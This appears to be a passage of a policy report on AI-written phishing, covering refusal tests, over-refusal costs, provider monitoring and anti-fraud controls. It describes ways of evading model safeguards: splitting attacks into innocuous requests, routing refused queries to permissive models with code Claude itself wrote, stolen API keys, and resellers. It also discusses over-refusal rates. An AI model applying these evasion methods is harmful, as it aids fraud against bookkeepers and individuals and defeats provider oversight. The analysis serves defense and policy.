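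A similar test for fraud could start by asking for a polite email about invoices and reveal only later that the sender is not the supplier. By then the model might already have written everything the criminal needs. Anthropic's reviewers noticed this weakness in other areas, where the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted. It also sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set.

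Refusals can also be incomplete. In Anthropic's tests on elections, a user kept rewording a request for a list of supporters with made-up identities. The model declined each time, but its refusals described how to put such a list together. A test that recorded only whether the model produced the list would have missed that help.

Other tests cover agents that carry out tasks themselves. Of 112 harmful tasks that involved operating a computer, Fable 5.1 refused 85.7% and Opus 5 refused 93.75%. If each task counts once, Fable 5.1 attempted 16 and Opus 5 attempted seven. The tasks included large-scale abuse and distributing harmful content. These categories are broad enough to include mass phishing, but Anthropic does not give a separate result for it.

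### The cost of refusing too much

Honest users greatly outnumber fraudsters, so even a low rate of mistaken refusals can affect many people. Suppose an assistant gets a million requests for business emails, of which 1,000 come from fraudsters. If it refuses 90% of the fraudulent requests and 1% of the others, it stops 900 fraudulent emails but also turns away 9,990 honest users, or about 11 for each fraudster refused. To lower that ratio to about one to one, it would have to refuse fewer than one in a thousand honest requests.

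A fraudster who needs one good email can respond to a refusal by rephrasing the request, trying another model or using a template. A legitimate user, such as an accountant who wants to remind a customer about an unpaid invoice, may instead give up on the assistant.

Anthropic's results suggest that current Claude models rarely refuse requests by mistake. The highest rate in the table, 1.54% for Sonnet 5 on the website, comes from requests chosen for their sensitive subjects. An ordinary email about an invoice should cause fewer refusals. But the instructions that made Fable 5.1 safer on the website also raised its rate of mistaken refusals from zero to 0.34%.

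Anthropic measured the same trade-off for Claude Code. It gave each model 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate ones related to security, and ran every request ten times.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Legitimate requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |

Opus 5 helped most with legitimate work but also refused the fewest malicious requests. Its successor, Opus 5.5, likewise helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model it was compared with and refused malicious ones least often, according to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). However, although Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 refused the same share of malicious requests, Mythos 5 completed more of the legitimate ones, so a model can become more helpful to honest users without helping attackers more.

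Refusing malicious requests while fulfilling legitimate ones may be harder with phishing. The malicious requests in the Claude Code test included writing malware and flooding websites with traffic, which differ technically from most legitimate work. A fraudulent email about an invoice can be identical to a real one, and in that case no assistant could tell them apart from the text alone.

### Where phishing falls in safety frameworks

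The largest providers publish frameworks that set out which dangers could delay a release or require stronger safeguards, and these focus mainly on disasters. Anthropic says its main framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, addresses catastrophic risks, such as help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers three tracked categories (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself), none of which is fraud.

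Phishing can fall under cybersecurity when it helps someone break into a computer. Anthropic's list of cyber activities includes "phishing to deliver malware" and smishing, which is phishing by text message. An email that asks a bookkeeper to pay an invoice into a new account delivers no malware and doesn't require a break-in. This kind of fraud has the largest reported losses per complaint, but it is the hardest to fit into the cybersecurity category.

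Anthropic also has thresholds for harmful manipulation in a separate framework for complying with regulations. A model reaches the first tier if it can automate more than half of the infrastructure work for an influence campaign that normally takes several sophisticated actors. To reach the second, it must run deceptive campaigns from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships, exploit trust and change people's beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

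Anthropic's test consists of two political scenarios, one about discouraging people from voting and one about deepening social divisions. It does not cover email fraud, though a fraudster could use some of the same abilities to win over a bookkeeper. To find out what Mythos 5.1 could do if it did not refuse, the company tested a version with less safety training. That version scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on the two scenarios, compared with 23.5 and 26 for Opus 5.

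Those scores are in the range for the second tier, but Anthropic calls the result inconclusive. The model scored close to the maximum, so the test can no longer distinguish between capable models. The people it tried to influence were simulated by Claude, so success against them does not show that the model could win the trust of real people. The fully trained models refused to take part in either scenario.

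It makes sense to treat phishing differently from a biological weapon because one fraudulent email usually harms one person or company, the losses are sometimes recoverable, and criminals have many substitutes for a model. But a threshold based on the worst single event can miss harm from many small losses, such as those in the FBI's phishing complaints.

Requests for phishing emails fall under a provider's ordinary safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers responses to challenging prompts and attempts to get around safeguards in different chapters from the tracked categories. A poor result on these tests can lead a company to retrain a model or add a filter, but it does not cross a published threshold for catastrophic risk.

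### Compliance, quality and uplift

Whether a model complies is a separate question from whether its email works, and both are separate from whether the model adds anything to what the attacker already had. Heiding and Lermen present their two experiments as one demonstration, from getting around the safeguards to deceiving real people. They measured whether the models complied and whether the emails worked, but not what the models added, because they had nothing to compare the models' emails with.

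A model that complies with phishing requests does not necessarily write effective emails. DeepSeek's model was among the models that complied with at least 70% of requests in at least one category, but none of its 40 emails got a click. Claude refused more often, yet one of its 22 emails succeeded. These samples are too small to rank the models, but they show why a refusal rate cannot substitute for a click rate.

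Meta's CyberSecEval 3, a set of security tests from 2024, focused on the quality of the attacks. Llama 3 models played the attacker in conversations with simulated victims, and another model judged how persuasive the attackers were. Anthropic's objection to its own influence test also applies to this one, because a simulated victim has no money to lose and no colleague to consult.

An email also has to get past filters. Kulal and colleagues cite an experiment in which a spam detector's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT. The drop could be because the model writes better spam, or because the detector had learned to recognize older messages.

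The clearest example of the third question is a test of Fable 5.1 on a different task, writing code that exploits security flaws. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. Outside testers then split the work into harmless-looking pieces without telling the model what the pieces were for. They ended up with a working exploit in four of ten sessions, but only after a less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help.

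Dividing the work in the same way would be easier with phishing, as the Iranian operators found when they split their web pages into small requests. A criminal can ask for a polite notice about a portal, a login form and a list of a company's suppliers in separate conversations. Combining them takes no special skill, and no single request contains the finished attack.

Refusals might still be useful even if they stop few determined criminals. They could discourage people who would not look for another tool, or slow the others down. Counting refused requests cannot measure that delay. A direct test would give groups of people with no phishing experience the same target but different tools, such as an assistant with its normal safeguards, an open-weight model, or templates and a translation program. Researchers could then compare how long each group took and send the finished emails to similar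 recipients. If the emails from the assistant group and the open-weight group got the same number of clicks, but the assistant group took an hour longer, the safeguards would have delayed each attacker by an hour.

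## Provider monitoring and its limits

A criminal can get around refusals by splitting an attack into harmless-looking requests, but if they all go to one provider, it can still connect them afterwards. Providers therefore monitor how people use their models, close accounts that break the rules and share what they find.

### Rules on fraud and impersonation

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits generating content for scams and for "phishing (including websites or domains that mimic legitimate webpages)". It also prohibits impersonating real people or organizations to mislead others. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation". OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies*, which covers an agent that carries out tasks on websites, also names phishing and fake storefronts.

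These rules give the provider grounds to close a criminal's account, but they don't stop him from typing a request. Both companies also regulate access. Anthropic prohibits opening several accounts to avoid detection, returning after a ban, and reselling Claude without permission. OpenAI requires companies to get its approval before they pass on direct access to its models.

Access rules can be easier to enforce than the ban on fraud, because the provider doesn't have to work out whether an invoice email is honest. Most of the accounts behind GTG-15001, the dating app business, were linked to Chinese reseller networks. Anthropic says it often catches such accounts through its general checks for account abuse.

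### How a pattern reveals fraud

An assistant has little reason to refuse any one request for an email about a new invoice portal. But if one user requests the same email in the name of 40 unrelated suppliers within a week, then asks for a login form that forwards passwords to Telegram, an investigator who sees all the requests will have little doubt that they are for phishing.

Combining signals also reduces false accusations. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts belong to fraudsters, and one warning sign appears in 80% of their accounts and 1% of honest ones. That sign would flag 800 fraudsters and 9,990 honest users, so only 7% of the flagged accounts would be fraudulent. Requiring a second sign that is equally accurate and independent of the first would leave 640 fraudsters and about 100 honest users, so 86% of the flagged accounts would be fraudulent. Real signs are rarely independent,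 however. An honest marketing agency, for example, may show two signs at once because it writes for many companies and has many accounts.

Providers search for such signs with classifiers, programs that automatically sort requests by how harmful they look. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* describes classifiers that block requests with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, as well as requests useful to both attackers and defenders, such as exploiting software flaws. OpenAI also uses automatic monitors for suspicious cyber activity.

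Improvements to these systems may do little against email fraud. Guru and colleagues are expanding Anthropic's classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high risk scores, but the highest- and lowest-risk accounts used spear phishing about equally often. Looking for phishing would therefore do little to help a detector find the most dangerous hackers.

Anthropic's investigators also look for links between accounts, such as shared servers. They traced the Iranian surveillance tools described earlier to 16 accounts run by two related units. Other investigations begin with a tip. OpenAI started investigating the Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, which some of the scammers used to contact their targets.

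Nobody knows how many malicious accounts a provider misses, so its detection rate can't be calculated from the number it catches. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues analyzed could be most of the attackers on Claude or a small fraction. Detection can also come too late to protect people. GTG-15001's personas had already talked to at least 25,000 people before the ban.

Monitoring has an advantage over email filters, which can only act once someone has sent a message. Anthropic can sometimes see an influence operation while people are still planning it and writing the material, and the same could apply to a large phishing campaign. But a fraudster who needs only two or three polite emails to steal $48,000 may never produce a pattern for monitoring to detect.

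### Bans and shared evidence

When a provider closes a group's accounts, it can also give other companies indicators (technical traces such as domains and network addresses). After banning GTG-15001, Anthropic published several of the group's domains, the address of a server it used and the names of its apps. It told Apple and Google how the apps evaded their app store review processes, and it informed the AI companies whose models the group had used for other tasks.

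Sharing information helps because each company sees a different part of a fraud. OpenAI acknowledged in an earlier scam case that it could not independently verify what happened outside its own tools. A bank or messaging service may know whether a victim paid, but not that a model wrote the messages. Some indicators quickly lose their value, though, such as a published domain, which helps a filter only until the criminal registers another one.

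Heiding and Lermen cite OpenAI's report that it had disrupted more than forty malicious networks, but that figure doesn't measure how many people this protected from fraud. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports bans on networks that probably came from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. In July 2026, the company reported banning another in Cambodia. The earlier bans may have worked if this was a new group, but if the same people had come back, the bans had stopped them for at most a few months.

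### Verified access for security professionals

Classifiers that block attackers also hinder people whose job is to test defenses. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in code, which could come from someone who wants to fix them or exploit them. OpenAI and Anthropic now relax some safeguards for people whose identity and work they have checked.

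Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three levels. The lowest covers defensive work such as analyzing malware, and individuals can join by verifying their identity with a government ID. The second is for organizations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and the third is for those that test critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data so it can watch for misuse.

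It is unclear how far this helps companies that send employees fake phishing emails as training. Anthropic's list of permitted activities includes "red teaming", or simulated attacks, but does not mention phishing exercises. Anthropic's usage policy exempts authorized security tests from its rules on breaking into computers, but the ban on phishing is in the section on fraud. OpenAI still blocks credential theft even for verified defenders, and its terms for government users explicitly prohibit phishing.

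Anthropic expects to reject some eligible applicants for verified access by mistake and says that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked. These errors matter to security professionals, but verified access makes little difference to most email fraud, because a criminal doesn't need special permission to ask for a notice about an invoice.

### New accounts, resellers and stolen keys

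The clearest evidence of how long a ban keeps someone out comes from a case unrelated to fraud. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists and other researchers access to Claude in countries where the company does not offer it. The operator was back within days, and within weeks he was using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities.

Large networks can prepare replacement accounts in advance. Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts used by the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Alibaba wanted Claude's answers to train its own models, so another assistant would not have served it as well. An ordinary phisher has less reason to go to such trouble to keep using one particular model.

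Resellers open accounts and sell access to them, which spares a fraudster most of the trouble of opening his own. They also make patterns harder to see. Anthropic found one account that passed on requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. An investigator looking at such an account sees several people's work mixed together, and one person's requests may be spread across many accounts.

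Criminals also steal API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a model at the company's expense. They find keys in public code and mobile apps, or take them during break-ins. Thieves can then use the model for free and stay hidden, because their requests appear to come from the key's owner. One French-speaking hacktivist ran his campaign this way for a month, rotating among stolen keys so that his requests blended in with the owners' traffic.

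A month would be long enough for a large phishing campaign. The software in the university experiment with tailored emails took 45 seconds per email, so at that speed an attacker could generate about 57,600 in 30 days. The owner of the key might notice the bill sooner, but at three cents per email the campaign would cost less than $2,000, which a company that already spends much more on AI could overlook.

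Buying access from criminals is risky. A group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Even criminals who get around bans and access controls may therefore be worse off because of them, if only because they risk being cheated.

Another gap in monitoring arises because some business customers can use models under "zero data retention", which means that the provider does not store their conversations. This protects confidential work, but it also prevents investigators from searching the conversations later. The platform for virologists used such a service to hide its customers' requests.

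### Work split between several companies

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work. Each provider then sees only some of the warning signs. In the example of the million accounts, flags based on both signs were right 86% of the time. If one company sees only the first sign and another sees only the second, each company's flags are right only 7% of the time. The companies could combine their evidence, but they usually have no reason to share information about an account until one of them suspects it.

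Software can also choose a model based on what each one refuses. After the ban in May, the operator of the research platform changed it to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models. He also wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude. Anthropic found that Claude had written much of the code, which he had described as a way to handle excessive refusals.

A phisher could do the same with less effort by asking one assistant for the email and another for the login form. Better safeguards at one company would then change which model he used without preventing the fraud. They would be more effective if every capable model had them, but no one can guarantee that once people can download models.

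### Models that run out of sight

A developer that publishes an open-weight model cannot read the requests of someone who runs it privately and has no account to close. Czybik and colleagues designed their experiment around an attacker who avoids providers for this reason. The tailored emails from their locally run models still got more clicks than generic phishing.

Providers cannot monitor open models that people run on their own hardware. This is the most serious limit on monitoring for email fraud, because the gap in capability between open and closed models matters less here than in other fields. An attacker looking for new flaws in well-defended software may need the best model available, but a phisher can use one that fits on a single graphics card. Nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

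Some attackers still prefer the big providers, perhaps for the convenience or the better answers. The Cambodian scammers used ChatGPT in 2026, and the Russian spies in GTG-20006 used Claude, although both could have used open-weight models. Losing access could therefore slow such groups, at least for a while. But the providers reported these cases themselves, so the cases cannot show how many other attackers have already moved to private models.

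Developers of open-weight models have to act before release. They can train a model to refuse, but Heiding and Lermen found Meta's and DeepSeek's open-weight models more likely to help than Claude or GPT-5. Users can also train a downloaded model further, and its developer cannot check what they train it to do.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is a more fundamental safeguard, because a model can't easily provide information it never learned. For example, a model trained without malware or descriptions of break-ins would probably be less useful for hacking.

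Phishing is harder to remove this way. A model learns to write a convincing invoice notice from ordinary business correspondence, and removing that correspondence would ruin the model for honest users. Filtering out phishing kits might make it slightly worse at collecting stolen passwords, but it could still build a login form.

Some open-weight models may also get part of their ability from closed ones. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, of training their models on Claude's answers without permission, and warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the resulting models. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in publicizing the danger. Preventing such copying would do little to reduce phishing, since older and smaller models already write well enough.

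### Controls that work whoever wrote the email

Other controls check who sent a message, where someone is logging in or who will receive a payment. They do not need to detect a model, so they work equally well whether the message came from a person, a template or an open-weight model. The table shows what four of these controls do against three kinds of attack.

| Control | Payment request forged from a supplier's real domain | Fake login page on a lookalike domain | New bank details from a hijacked mailbox |
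|---|---|---|---|
| Enforced DMARC | Usually keeps the email out of the inbox | No effect | No effect |
| Phishing-resistant login | No effect | Login fails | Makes the mailbox harder to hijack |
| Payment call-back | Exposes the fraud | No effect | Exposes the fraud |
| Fast takedown | No effect | Limits the number of victims | No effect |

DMARC has the narrowest effect, because criminals it stops from forging Alderpoint's exact domain can still register a lookalike for a few dollars. The reason to use DMARC is therefore that it blocks the most convincing false address, though it may not reduce a company's total losses.

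A phishing-resistant login, which ties the user's proof of identity to the real domain, stops both copied pages and live relays. OpenAI requires this kind of protection for verified defenders. Anthropic requires it for the two higher levels of its program and will extend it to the lowest on December 15, 2026. These requirements show that both companies trust the method with their own sensitive services, but not how many attacks it stops.

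This kind of login does not stop the device code phishing that GTG-20006 used, because the victim logs in at the genuine address. Companies also have to restrict the use of device codes to approve new devices. A secure login also cannot stop a bookkeeper from paying a false invoice.

A payment call-back addresses that problem. Before changing a supplier's bank details, the bookkeeper phones a number she already has on file. Calling a number from the email would be useless, since the criminal could answer. At Corran Homes, the bookkeeper did ask whether the change was real, but by replying to the fraudulent email.

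A five-minute call costs $2.88 of her time at the average American wage, so the practice pays for itself if it prevents one $48,000 fraud in about 16,700 calls. This assumes she calls even when the request is urgent and appears to come from her boss. The evidence that late checks can work comes mostly from individual cases, such as the retired physician whose bank declined a fraudulent transaction and the Oregon city whose bank recalled its transfer.

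Faster takedown helps most against large campaigns. Suppose a fake page gets one victim a minute for five hours. Removing it after 33 minutes, the median Netcraft reports for its own takedowns, leaves 33 victims instead of 300, and removing it after ten minutes leaves ten. But somebody has to find the page first, and many phishing kits block visitors from security companies. A page built for one bookkeeper may have deceived its target before anyone reports it.

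### Who should do more

Heiding and Lermen argue that voluntary efforts by providers are not enough, because they vary between companies and nobody can enforce them. They want governments to consider making monitoring mandatory and holding AI companies liable for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. A legal minimum would put the most pressure on companies whose models comply most readily, making it harder for criminals refused by one assistant to switch to another.

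Holding a company liable for a single email would be difficult. The victim would have to find out which model wrote it and show that better safeguards would have prevented the loss. The company could reply that the criminal could have used an old template or an open-weight model instead. The argument for liability would be stronger in a case like GTG-15001, where one company's model sent millions of messages and the company had records of them.

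Czybik and colleagues focus on the people and organizations that receive the emails. They recommend publishing less personal information that attackers can link to an email address, training employees to recognize tailored phishing, and using technical safeguards to limit the damage when someone makes a mistake. The safeguards seem the most promising, because they still work when the email is convincing. Publishing less is harder for a university, because its researchers need other people to find them.

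The two positions overlap. Heiding and Lermen also support cryptographic proof of who sent a message, since a fraudulent email can be identical to a real one. They also propose identity checks for anyone who buys a domain, which could make it harder to register lookalike domains in bulk. But GTG-50020 had software that got past automated identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces, and the group stole real people's documents. Criminals could use similar methods on a company that sells domains.

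Controls at the recipient's end also have to protect people who cannot set them up. An older person at home has no finance department to check payments and cannot require call-backs and secure logins as a large company can, so the most useful controls for her are those her bank and email provider turn on by default. Monitoring by model providers can help most against operations that rely on a model for thousands of conversations. These operations leave more evidence than a criminal who needs a single email, and they would find it harder to replace the model.
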